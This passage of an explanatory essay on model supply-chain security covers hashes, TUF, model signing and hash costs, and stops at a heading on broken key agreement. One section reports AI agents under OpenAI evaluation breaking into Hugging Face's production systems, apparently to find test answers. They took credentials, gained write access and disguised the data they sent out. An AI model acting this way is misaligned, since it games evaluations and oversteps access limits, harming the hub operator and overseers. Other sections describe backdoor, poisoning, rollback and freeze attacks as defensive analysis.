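A sceptic could argue that hashes and encrypted connections are a distraction, because the known attackers on Hugging Face published their own malicious files and the network delivered them unaltered. Some attacks did not involve a model. In December 2026 attackers filled Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages that led to malware, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Publishing a malicious file takes only a free account, while changing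 someone's download requires access to the network or a server. There seems to be no public case of an attacker altering a popular model between the hub and its users.

The sceptic is right about what has caused the known harm, except that some of the malicious files, which the channel also delivered intact, came from honest publishers whose systems attackers had broken into. This happened with LiteLLM and with Xinference, a program for running models on servers. *A Poisoned Xinference Package Targets AI Inference Servers* describes the poisoned Xinference releases of April 2026.

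The channel still needs protection. Attacks in transit are rare partly because TLS makes them difficult. As late as 2017, Gu and colleagues warned about model files hosted on plain HTTP servers. If hubs dropped encryption because these attacks are rare, attackers would again have an easy way to tamper with downloads.

The lack of reports is also weak evidence. A malicious publisher's file sits on a public page, where Düzgün and others can scan it. But if an attacker changes a file for one victim, only that victim has the altered copy, and the usual download tools don't compare it with the published hash. If each such attack had a 1% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the probability that fifty attacks would all go unnoticed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The 1% is only an assumption, but nobody noticed the wrong hash of Network in Network, even though it was publicly visible.

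In June 2026 Unit 42 demonstrated a way to hijack models being uploaded to Google's Vertex AI. The attack diverted an honest owner's upload into storage that the attacker controlled, where the attacker could replace the sound file with a poisoned one before the service loaded it, as VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison* explains. Comparing the hash of the loaded file with the hash of the original would have exposed the replacement.

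For someone who tries out strangers' models at home, spending ten minutes finding out who published a model is probably more useful than checking its hash. A company that has already checked the publisher, examined the model and put it on thousands of machines needs to know whether each machine has the file it examined. It can find out with a few minutes of computing time by comparing each file's hash with one recorded in its own systems. That recorded hash would remain useful if someone broke into the hub itself, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

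## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026: when the distribution point itself is compromised

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. They read internal datasets, took credentials that Hugging Face's services use, and gained permission to change some of the company's source code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in.

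People who download from the hub mainly need to know whether the agents changed any files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It described the company's published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) as "verified clean". The claim about packages and images is stronger, because it reports the result of a check rather than only a lack of evidence.

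### What the company checked

The full report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* list the report's findings about integrity. The last column of the table shows what each kind of evidence could miss.

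| Finding | Evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published packages and container images are unchanged | Their hashes match the expected ones | A change to both the file and the expected hash |
| Source code is unchanged | A review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes | A change that looks authorised |
| The agents read an internal database but did not write to it | Records from the machines that Hugging Face examined | Activity on other machines |
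| Public models, datasets and Spaces are unaffected | Apparently, a reconstruction of the agents' actions | Actions missing from the reconstruction |

The evidence is strongest for the Python packages, because PyPI keeps its own hash of each file and does not let a publisher replace a file under the same name. To reach users through PyPI, the agents would have had to publish a new version, which everyone could see. For the container images, a matching hash is much weaker evidence if the agents could also change the expected hashes where Hugging Face stored them. noze does not say where that was.

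The source code has some protection. Git includes the previous revision's identifier when it computes a new one, so a change to an old revision alters every later identifier. A developer with a copy from before the break-in would notice that the histories differ. New changes are harder to judge, since someone has to decide which ones were authorised. The agents had write access, and according to noze they opened a pull request (a proposal to change the code). The finding presumably means that no such change took effect. Dubach points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the agents were unable to make one.

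For the public models, noze mentions no comparison of hashes. The company's conclusion seems to rest on what it could reconstruct of the agents' behaviour. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the report's summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions. Investigators found these actions in logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. The investigators retrieved only some of the agents' logs, and the agents had disguised much of what they sent. A plain search of the logs turned up a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding.

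Hugging Face could have checked the models directly by hashing every stored file again and comparing the results with the pointer files in a backup made before 9 July, when the agents began their campaign. It may have done this without describing it. At the speed Dhekne measured, hashing a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take one processor 36 days, or a thousand processors just under an hour. That is a lot of computing, but a company that already stores the files can afford it.

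### How much "no evidence" is worth

Suppose that p is the probability, before any investigation, that the agents changed a public file, and d is the probability that the investigation would detect such a change. If the investigation finds nothing, the probability that they changed a file after all is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 5% and d = 90%, this comes to about 0.5%. If the investigation would detect only a quarter of such changes, the result is 3.8%, not much below the initial 5%. A hash comparison that covers every file and uses a trustworthy reference has a d of nearly 1, so almost no doubt remains about the files as they are now.

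All these numbers are assumptions, but there are good reasons to think that p was low. The agents wanted test answers, and a backdoor in someone's model would not have helped them. The only customer content Hugging Face says they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with such tests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the report, as saying that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action. If a criminal or a government broke into the hub to poison a popular model, p would be much higher, and the same search of the same logs would be much less reassuring.

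Even a complete hash comparison shows only that the files match the reference on the day of the check, not what the hub sent to each user before then. An attacker could replace a model for an hour, wait for a particular company to download it, and then restore the original, so that every hash would match afterwards. To rule this out, the operator needs download logs that the attacker could not edit, or copies that users kept of what they downloaded.

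Outsiders also have to rely on the company's own account for most of this. Hugging Face had help from outside forensic specialists, but Dubach found no published findings from them by 16 August. OpenAI confirmed in a technical report that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but it is not well placed to vouch for the hub's files. Hugging Face has corrected its account several times, for example on how long the campaign lasted and what the five datasets contained, but it has not withdrawn its statement about tampering.

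An operator can prepare better evidence before a break-in. Once a day, a hub could hash the current revision of every repository, hash those values in pairs, and continue until a single value remains. It could then publish that value somewhere the hub cannot alter it later, such as a newspaper or a public log run by others. After a break-in, the hub could prove to anyone that a given repository still had the revision recorded earlier. For 3.3 million repositories the tree has 22 levels, so each proof consists of 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes. Hugging Face does not appear to publish such a value.

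### What users could check for themselves

A user who had downloaded a model before the break-in could compare that copy with the one on the hub. If `hf cache verify` reports a mismatch for the same revision, one of the two copies has changed. The attacker could hide a change to the hub's copy only by still showing the old checksum while serving a different file, and a user who downloaded the file again and hashed it would discover that.

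A user who had recorded only the full revision identifier could fetch the repository with Git, which recomputes the identifiers from the data it receives. The revision identifier covers the pointer files, which contain the hashes of the weights. If the user also hashed the weights and compared the results with the pointer files, that one identifier would be enough to check many gigabytes of data.

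Someone with neither could look for a copy elsewhere, on another hub or with a colleague. The copy would have to date from before 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, because a mirror that updated on the 12th might have copied an altered file. Model developers are in the best position to check their files, because they usually still have the originals. If the developer of each widely used model had downloaded it again and compared its hash with the original's, together they could have checked most of what people use without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

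Few users seem to have kept the necessary records. *Silent Injection* (Hinds and Kammel) examined 1,668 popular GitHub projects that use Hugging Face's Transformers library and found that 99% were set up so that someone could substitute a different model unnoticed.

Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This matters for integrity as well as privacy, because a stolen token lets someone upload files in an author's name.

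### An earlier warning: the conversion service

Researchers had already shown that an attacker could misuse Hugging Face's services to change other people's models. In February 2024, HiddenLayer examined a service on the hub that converted models from formats such as pickle into safetensors. Users could submit any model, and the service's account, SFconvertbot, then sent the model's owner a pull request with the converted file.

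The service had to open an unsafe file to convert it, and HiddenLayer found that it did so without any special protection. An attacker could take over the service by submitting a malicious model. The attacker could then propose changes to any repository on the hub under the bot's name, and tamper with models that other people submitted for conversion.

Repository owners still had to accept the proposal, but they had good reason to trust this account, which offered to make their models safer. Comparing hashes would not have helped them decide, because conversion changes the file's hash even when every weight stays the same. They could have loaded both files on an isolated machine and compared the weights, but that is more work than converting the model themselves.

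Wiz reported a related weakness. Its researchers ran their own code in Hugging Face's environment and used it to gain write access to the central registry for container images. An attacker might have been able to replace images there. Researchers found the problem in both cases, and neither company's work shows that an attacker had used it. Both cases showed, well before July 2026, that a hub that processes strangers' files is exposed to whatever those files contain.

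### Designing a repository to survive a break-in

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification for distributing software updates. Its designers assumed that attackers will sooner or later get into the server or steal some of the keys, and tried to limit what they can do next. Instead of one key that signs everything, it has four required roles, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes. Each signs its own small file of information about the repository:

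- Root lists the keys that belong to each role and how many of them must sign. The root keys themselves stay offline, for example on hardware devices that several people keep in different places.
- Targets lists the files that users may install, with their lengths and hashes. It can delegate part of this work, so that each project signs the list of its own files.
- Snapshot gives the current version number of every such list.
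- Timestamp identifies the current snapshot. The server signs it again at short intervals, such as once a day, so its key has to be online.

A role can require signatures from at least k of its n keys. An attacker then has to steal k keys, while the owners can lose n − k and still sign. If the probability of theft is q for each key, and the thefts are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability

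Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of n. For q = 5% and three signatures out of five, this is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

The calculation depends heavily on the thefts being independent. At Hugging Face, according to Dubach, the agents opened one bundle of secrets that contained 136 keys. If all five signing keys are in one such bundle, requiring three signatures adds no protection. The specification separates the roles for this reason, and the root keys belong offline, where someone who controls the servers cannot reach them.

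The user's program starts with a trusted copy of the root file, which usually comes with the program. When it looks for updates, it works through the roles in order:

1. It fetches any newer root files. The old keys and the new ones must both have signed each change, so the program can follow a replacement of keys.
2. It fetches the timestamp and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
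3. It fetches the snapshot that the timestamp names, and checks that no list in it has a lower version number than before.
4. It fetches the list of files and checks that its version is the one in the snapshot.
5. It downloads the file it wants and compares the length and hash with the list.

The last step is the hash check from the earlier cases. The other steps establish that the hash is current and comes from someone with authority to approve the file.

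### A rollback attack

In a rollback attack, someone passes off an old version with a known flaw as the newest one. An attacker who controls a server could, for example, offer version 5.2 of Transformers, which still had the configuration-file flaw, as the latest release. The file is genuine, so its hash matches, and if the developers signed it, the signature is valid. A user who installs it is exposed to a flaw that the developers have already fixed.

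Suppose instead that the server uses TUF. On Monday, the user's program downloads timestamp 40 and snapshot 40, which specifies version 12 of the list for Transformers, including the repaired release. On Tuesday, the attacker sends the previous week's files: timestamp 33, snapshot 33 and version 11 of the list, which names 5.2 as the newest release. Every signature is valid, but the program rejects the files because timestamp 33 is older than the timestamp 40 it stored on Monday.

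A newly installed computer has no record of previous timestamps, so it has to rely on the expiry date. If each timestamp is valid for one day, timestamp 33 expired long ago and the new computer rejects it too.

An intruder who has also stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys, which are on the server, can sign a new timestamp 41 and a new snapshot 41 that point to version 11 of the list. The first computer still refuses the old list, because it has already seen version 12. The new computer accepts it until that list expires, which may be months away. But the intruder cannot make either computer accept a file of his own, because he does not have the keys that sign the lists.

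An attacker with stolen keys can also raise the version numbers so far that every genuine update afterwards looks like a rollback. The Update Framework's name for this is a fast-forward attack. The operator can recover by using the offline root keys to replace the stolen ones. Users' programs then discard the version numbers that the stolen keys had signed.

### A freeze attack

In a freeze attack, the attacker withholds updates. He saves Monday's files, and when a security fix appears on Tuesday, he keeps sending users the saved files. The version number never goes down, so the check that stops rollbacks doesn't detect the attack. The hashes and signatures are also valid, so the user's program reports that everything is up to date, possibly for months.

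The program can detect this only from the expiry date. If Monday's timestamp is valid for 24 hours, the program can tell on Tuesday that the server has not sent a fresh one, and it can warn the user. The attacker can delay an update unnoticed only until the timestamp expires, provided that the user's computer clock is right. If he has the timestamp key, he can keep signing fresh timestamps, and the limit becomes the expiry date of the snapshot or, if he has the snapshot key too, of the lists.

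The Update Framework (TUF) cannot guarantee that an update reaches the user. *tuf spec*, an older version of its specification, states that an attacker who controls the connection can always block the update, and aims only to make sure the failure is noticed. For a company with a thousand machines, a warning on the first day is still much better than discovering the blocked updates after a break-in.

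The table shows what an attacker on the server can do with different sets of keys.

| Keys the attacker has | Malicious file | Old version | Withholding updates unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Users refuse it | Users refuse it once they have seen a newer one or the timestamp has expired | Until the timestamp expires |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Users refuse it | New users may accept it | Until the lists expire |
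| Also enough keys of one project | Possible for that project | Possible for that project | Indefinitely for that project |
| Enough root keys | Possible for everything | Possible for everything | Indefinitely |

Users who pin an exact hash are safe from rollback without any of this, but they face both attacks again when they look for a newer version.

The expiry dates are also the part that operators like least. If a fault or an expired credential stops the server from renewing the timestamp, every user's program stops updating, just as it would in an attack. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular renewals by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a fairly narrow threat. A longer validity period causes fewer false alarms but gives an attacker more time. A day seems reasonable for a library that gets urgent security fixes, while a month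 would probably do for a dataset that changes once a year.

### Who uses it

In 2020, the Python community accepted PEP 458, a plan to add TUF to PyPI. More than six years later, PyPI does not appear to have deployed it, and someone who installs a package with pip still relies on TLS and the hashes that PyPI supplies. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys for checking its signatures, so PyPI's attestations depend on TUF indirectly. API Evangelist, a site about technical standards, also lists Notary, a tool for signing container images, as based on TUF.

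The accepted plan would not have stopped an intruder like the one at Hugging Face. PyPI receives new files all day and cannot wait for someone to fetch an offline key for each, so under this plan it would sign the lists for projects with online keys. This protects users from a malicious mirror or delivery network. But an intruder who breaks into PyPI and gains use of the online keys can still have malicious files signed, at least until the holders of the offline keys replace the online ones. A second proposal, PEP 480, would prevent this by having developers sign their own files, but it requires hundreds of thousands of developers to look after keys.

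No large model hub appears to have adopted TUF either. A hub would face the same choice, with millions of repositories and many authors who upload one model and never return. The specification would allow it to ask for authors' own signatures only on the most popular models and sign the rest automatically. An intruder could then still replace an obscure model, but not the ones that most people download. The hub's download tools would also have to require the authors' signatures on those popular models, because otherwise the intruder could leave them out.

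## Signing models: the OpenSSF standard and public signature logs

A hub can require authors' signatures only if authors have a practical way to sign a folder of many files, which may total hundreds of gigabytes. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that maintains security tools for open-source software, released version 1.0 of model-signing, a program for doing this. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote that the hubs did not indicate whether an uploaded model was the one its developers had intended to release. According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a participant at a September 2024 meeting had already said that verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author was an open problem.

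### Signing a folder of files and checking it

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format that the program uses. A developer who signs a model runs the program on its folder, and it does the following:

1. It computes a hash, such as SHA-256, of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the file that defines how to split text into tokens).
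2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file, which the developer publishes beside the model.

Signing the manifest protects every file it lists. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends this over signing each file separately, because an attacker could then combine new weights with an old chat template and both signatures would still be valid. A manifest also lets a program hash several files at once, and check only the files it needs when a hub offers the same model in several formats. Because the signature is in its own file, developers don't have to change any model format to hold it.

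To verify the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The user also has to tell the program which signer to expect, since otherwise it would accept a valid signature from anyone.

The table shows how an attacker who controls the download might try to get a changed model past this check.

| Attacker's change | Result |
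|---|---|
| Alters the chat template | The template's hash does not match the manifest |
| Also writes the new hash into the manifest | The signature does not match the manifest |
| Signs the new manifest himself | The signer is not the one the user expects |
| Deletes the signature | The program must refuse unsigned models |
| Adds a file | The program must refuse files that are not in the manifest |
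| Substitutes an older signed version | The check succeeds |

Old versions of a model pass signature verification because OMS has no equivalent of TUF's version numbers and expiry dates. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that an attacker could also substitute a different model from the same signer. It proposes that the program that checks the signer also check the model's name and, where possible, its version.

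### Signing with a login instead of a long-lived key

Developers can sign with a key of their own or with a certificate from their company. Either way they have to keep a private key safe for as long as users rely on it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a method that avoids this:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys for this one model.
2. The developer logs in to an online account, and the account provider issues a signed token stating who logged in. An automated training workflow can get a token for its own identity.
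3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to that identity. The certificate is valid only for a short time, long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.
5. The program discards the private key and stores the certificate and the proof with the signature.

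A user's program can still accept the signature on a model downloaded years after the certificate expired, because the log recorded the signature while the certificate was valid.

### How a log proves that it contains an entry

Sigstore's log is a Merkle tree, the same structure of paired hashes that a hub could use to record its repositories before a break-in. The single value at the top is called the root. Suppose the log has eight entries with hashes h₁ to h₈, and a user wants to know whether it contains the third. The log sends h₄, h₁₂ (the hash of the first pair) and h₅₆₇₈ (the combined hash of the last four). The user already has the third entry and so can compute h₃ and then, writing ‖ for joining two values:

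- h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the log's published root, the entry is in the log. A false entry could pass this check only if someone found two inputs with the same hash.

Eight entries need three hashes because 8 = 2³, and a log of N entries needs about log₂ N. For 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. If the log doubles, the proof grows by only 32 bytes. To check the root without the tree, a user would need the hashes of all the entries, about 34 gigabytes.

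The proof is reliable only if the root is trustworthy. According to *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), a log makes tampering detectable provided someone preserves its roots and exports them. If the only copy of the roots is on the log's own server, an operator can delete an entry and compute a new root. An outside observer who kept yesterday's root can ask for a second short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Observers also have to compare roots with each other, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

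### Why someone has to watch the log

If an attacker signs a backdoored model with a developer's stolen login, the token is genuine and every user's check succeeds. The log cannot prevent this, because it cannot distinguish the attacker from the developer. It only ensures that the attacker leaves a public entry under the developer's name.

A company that watches the log can see when a rogue insider uses its signing workflow to release a model in its name. The log does not prevent the release, so Sigstore's claim that monitoring stops insiders from doing this is too strong.

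Watching the log means comparing every new entry under one's own name with a list of genuine releases. A company can automate this, but someone who uploads one model as a hobby and never returns will probably not do it. A daily check could easily come too late for an attack as short as the one on LiteLLM. Finding an entry that isn't on the list does not invalidate the signature, so the developer still has to get users or the hub to reject the file.

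The log also doesn't record where a file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. This helps most users because they can check a copy from any mirror, but they can't use the signature to check whether their program contacted the right server.

### The case for signing, and what a signature leaves open

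Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the supply chain for open models has weaknesses and that attackers have already exploited some of them. For example, an attacker might replace a model with malware, or a developer might train one on poisoned data or with a vulnerable framework. The researchers propose using Sigstore so that publishers can sign their models and prove facts about their datasets.

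Their conference slides, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, mark eight points of attack. Five of them come before the model is finished:

- an unauthorised change to the source
- a break-in at the source repository
- training from modified source
- a compromised dependency
- a compromised training process

A signature made after training does not help with any of these, because the developer signs the damaged model. It helps when someone uploads a modified model or breaks into the hub. It helps against the eighth, in which a user picks a compromised model, only if the user knows which signer to expect. Meiklejohn and colleagues call signing "a first step" that provides a basic notion of integrity.

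Their proposal for datasets could cover part of the gap. A developer could use a Merkle tree to publish a single hash that commits to the whole training set, and later prove that a certain item is or is not in it. Proof of inclusion works as it does in the log. To prove absence, the developer sorts the items by their hashes and shows that the missing item's hash would fall between two neighbouring entries. This could tell an artist whether a picture is on the developer's list. Showing that the developer trained on that list and nothing else would take separate evidence about the training run.

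CoSAI suggests treating every signature as a claim by a named party. The simplest claim is that a model has a certain hash. A developer can also claim that the model came from a certain process and certain data, or that it achieved a certain test score. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it, but not that the claim is true. If a claim turns out to be false, users know whom to stop trusting, but this does not protect those who had already relied on it.

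A signature cannot show that a model is harmless, that its developer trained it as described or that it has no backdoor. Gu and colleagues could have put a valid signature on their backdoored networks.

CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but says it means the risk of a hub altering a model is "completely eliminated". That is true only for users who verify the signature themselves and refuse unsigned models. Much of the published case for model signing comes from the people who built it. Maruseac, a Google engineer who leads the OpenSSF group, co-wrote Meiklejohn's paper and was an editor of CoSAI's. That is a reason to look for independent evidence of how signing works in practice, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

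### Templates and settings outside the signature

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) examined deployments where developers sign the weights but not the text files around them. They left the models unchanged but modified the wrapper, which puts the user's question into a prompt and formats the answer, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. When a hidden marker in the wrapper and the values in the settings file both passed a check, the wrapper inserted text, such as a banner, into the model's answers.

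In Arif and colleagues' main test, on five models, the inserted text came through in 91–100% of cases without any defence. With a signature on the weights and packages alone, it still came through in 75–82%. That signature does not cover the wrapper, so the drop is not good evidence that partial signing helps. The researchers attribute rates below 100% to the way programs format, parse and filter the answers. If the signature also covers the wrapper and settings, the attack fails because any change to either file invalidates the signature.

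Their attack is more elaborate than necessary. It works only on a machine that has the attacker's secret key, which someone who just downloaded the files would not have. The conclusion about signatures still holds, since Mir2k changed a chat template without a secret key. OMS can cover all these files, but only if the developer includes them in the folder and the user's program checks them.

### Signed originals and unsigned conversions

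A signature can also cover a file that hardly anyone runs. Model developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, but people with ordinary computers use quantised versions with perhaps four bits per weight, often converted by a third party. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and compare hashes to confirm that a converted file came from the signed original. They found that 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 contained a model.

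None of the 198 recorded enough information to reproduce the conversion exactly. For 148 of them, the original weights and any other data used in the conversion were available, but none described the computer and compiler settings used. GGUF has no field for these, and only 19 of the descriptions gave the version of the conversion program. By comparison, the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, have worked on this problem for a decade and can reproduce more than 96% of its packages exactly.

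The conversions can be repeated. For four repositories that disclosed their inputs, Liu and Tsai first followed the published descriptions and could not reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit format. They then added two missing details: whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, which changes how the result is rounded, and how many bits each part of the model gets. With these, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors, and five of eight on ARM processors.

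A signature on a converted model file proves who published it, but a dishonest converter can also sign a backdoored version. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything they used, so that anyone can repeat the conversion. They found one compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure. Accepting small differences between files instead would be risky, because in their tests, tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding, and their statistical check missed a carefully targeted change.

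Repeating the conversion does not detect every attack. An attacker can prepare original weights that behave well until someone quantises them, and a correct conversion then produces the harmful file every time.

### How long it takes to hash a large model

Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing an 8.6-gigabyte model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Their graphics-processor version sped up SHA-3, a newer function, 269-fold. The speedup for SHA-256 was smaller, at most about 52-fold on the fastest card, because ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The tree method also gives a different value from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so signers and users have to agree on which one to use.

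For larger models, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that checking 100 gigabytes takes several minutes on an ordinary processor, and that a model approaching a terabyte could take tens of minutes. A company with 10,000 variants of 50 gigabytes each would need 50 to 100 hours to check them one after another on a fast processor, or about 18 days at the speed Dhekne measured.

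Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds when models are loaded on Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops programs across a group of machines. Many companies run models this way, and delays matter because each new copy of a model can't start until its weights arrive. Using files of random data the size of real models, he compared a plain download with two ways of computing a SHA-256 hash.

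| Size | Download only | Hash during the download | Hash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time. A separate pass over the 140-gigabyte file added about 20 minutes, or 53%. Most of that was probably spent reading the disk, since reading the file at the test disk's maximum speed takes about 18 minutes. A graphics processor would not have helped much here, because Gan and Ghodsi's speedups are for weights already in the card's memory.

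However, a hash computed during the download cannot detect later changes to the model on disk. Spoczynski and Melara want to hash the weights on the graphics processor that will run them, to shorten the time between the check and the use. Hashing during the download is enough for a hobbyist who downloads a model once, but a company that worries about insiders has more reason to check again later.

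Neither Gan and Ghodsi's times nor Kliukovkin's include the time spent contacting Sigstore's servers. That time does not grow with the size of the model, and Kliukovkin left measuring it for later.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the largest known user of OMS. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. In its security documentation, however, NVIDIA writes only that it has "started signing" the catalogue's models and that complete coverage is an eventual goal. The two accounts may differ because the catalogue still includes older, unsigned models.

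One of the signed models is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these files. To check whether they match Meta's release, a user would also need a signature from Meta, or a way to repeat whatever NVIDIA did to the weights.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach, which Google's security team prototyped with Kaggle. Authors uploaded their models, and the hub signed them automatically, using each author's Kaggle account as the identity. The hub then verified the signature and displayed the model as signed. This approach requires no extra work from authors, and it would help users tell Meta's real account from a fake one.

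Having the hub sign for authors gives much less protection if someone breaks into the hub. The hub confirms who has logged in, so an intruder who controlled that system could obtain certificates in any author's name and display the "signed" label on anything. The public log would still contain an entry for each false signature, but authors would have to look for it, and many would not know that the hub signs for them. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment, and it does not show that Kaggle's authors generally sign their models.

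There seem to be no published figures on how many people verify model signatures. Sigstore's log cannot supply them, because it records signing and not checking. What is public about the tools suggests that the number is small. NVIDIA's software for running models checks the files' checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure. The user has to:

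1. find the 64-character identifier of the model's configuration;
2. look up the matching version in a file inside the container;
3. download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate with three separate commands;
4. run the verification program.

As written, the instructions have the user download and check a separate copy of the model, not the one the container already uses. The certificate comes from NVIDIA's own server, so an attacker who controlled both that server and the catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, much as an attacker on a hub can replace a file and its hash. Users can avoid this by keeping the certificate from an earlier download or getting it by another route.

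Automatic signature checks exist for Kubernetes but are not yet routine. Red Hat ships a tool that verifies OMS signatures before a program starts, but administrators have to mark each program it should check. Kliukovkin has proposed adding verification to the component that downloads weights in KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he published his study.

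Kliukovkin's design has two settings. In the strict one, the model does not start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the check fails for any reason. The other only issues a warning, and he intends it for companies that are still moving to signed models. The strict setting lets an attacker who controls the storage stop a service by deleting the model's signature. He considers this the right trade-off, because the same attacker could otherwise delete the signature and substitute a different model.

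## The cryptography warnings of December 2026: what happens when the algorithms weaken

Hashes, TLS and signatures all rely on mathematical problems that attackers cannot feasibly solve. In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies warned that some of the problems behind today's cryptography are easier than people had thought. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for protecting America's military and classified systems, urged the owners, operators and suppliers of those systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (NSA, 2026).

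A large enough quantum computer could break most of the key agreement and signature algorithms in use today, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but are designed to withstand attacks by quantum ones. NIST published its first replacements in 2024: ML-KEM for key agreement, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

### What the agencies and companies disclosed

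In a joint statement on the same day, NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) notes that this wording would fit an attack that already works but costs so much that few organisations could run it.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate danger. They are keeping their methods secret and have brought forward the switch of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

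Neither the agencies nor the companies named an algorithm. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) adds that the agencies did not disclose how much security the affected algorithms have lost or what an attack would cost. NSA's guidance lists methods that operators should find and remove, but the list is poor evidence of what the models found. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not describe these methods as broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway.

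Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the Financial Times that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The agency also saw no immediate threat. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the American call for a faster transition (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

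A different result, published a day or so before the warning, caused some confusion. Anthropic released research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and said it was now somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) describes the attack as having little practical relevance for now, because it would require a quantum computer larger than the universe. NIST (2026) reviewed the research and remains confident in its standards. The two companies say that the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to this research.

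Someone who downloads models can't tell from any of this whether a particular tool is affected. But it is possible to work out the consequences of a break for each kind of algorithm, because they depend mainly on what the algorithm does.

### If an attacker could break key agreement

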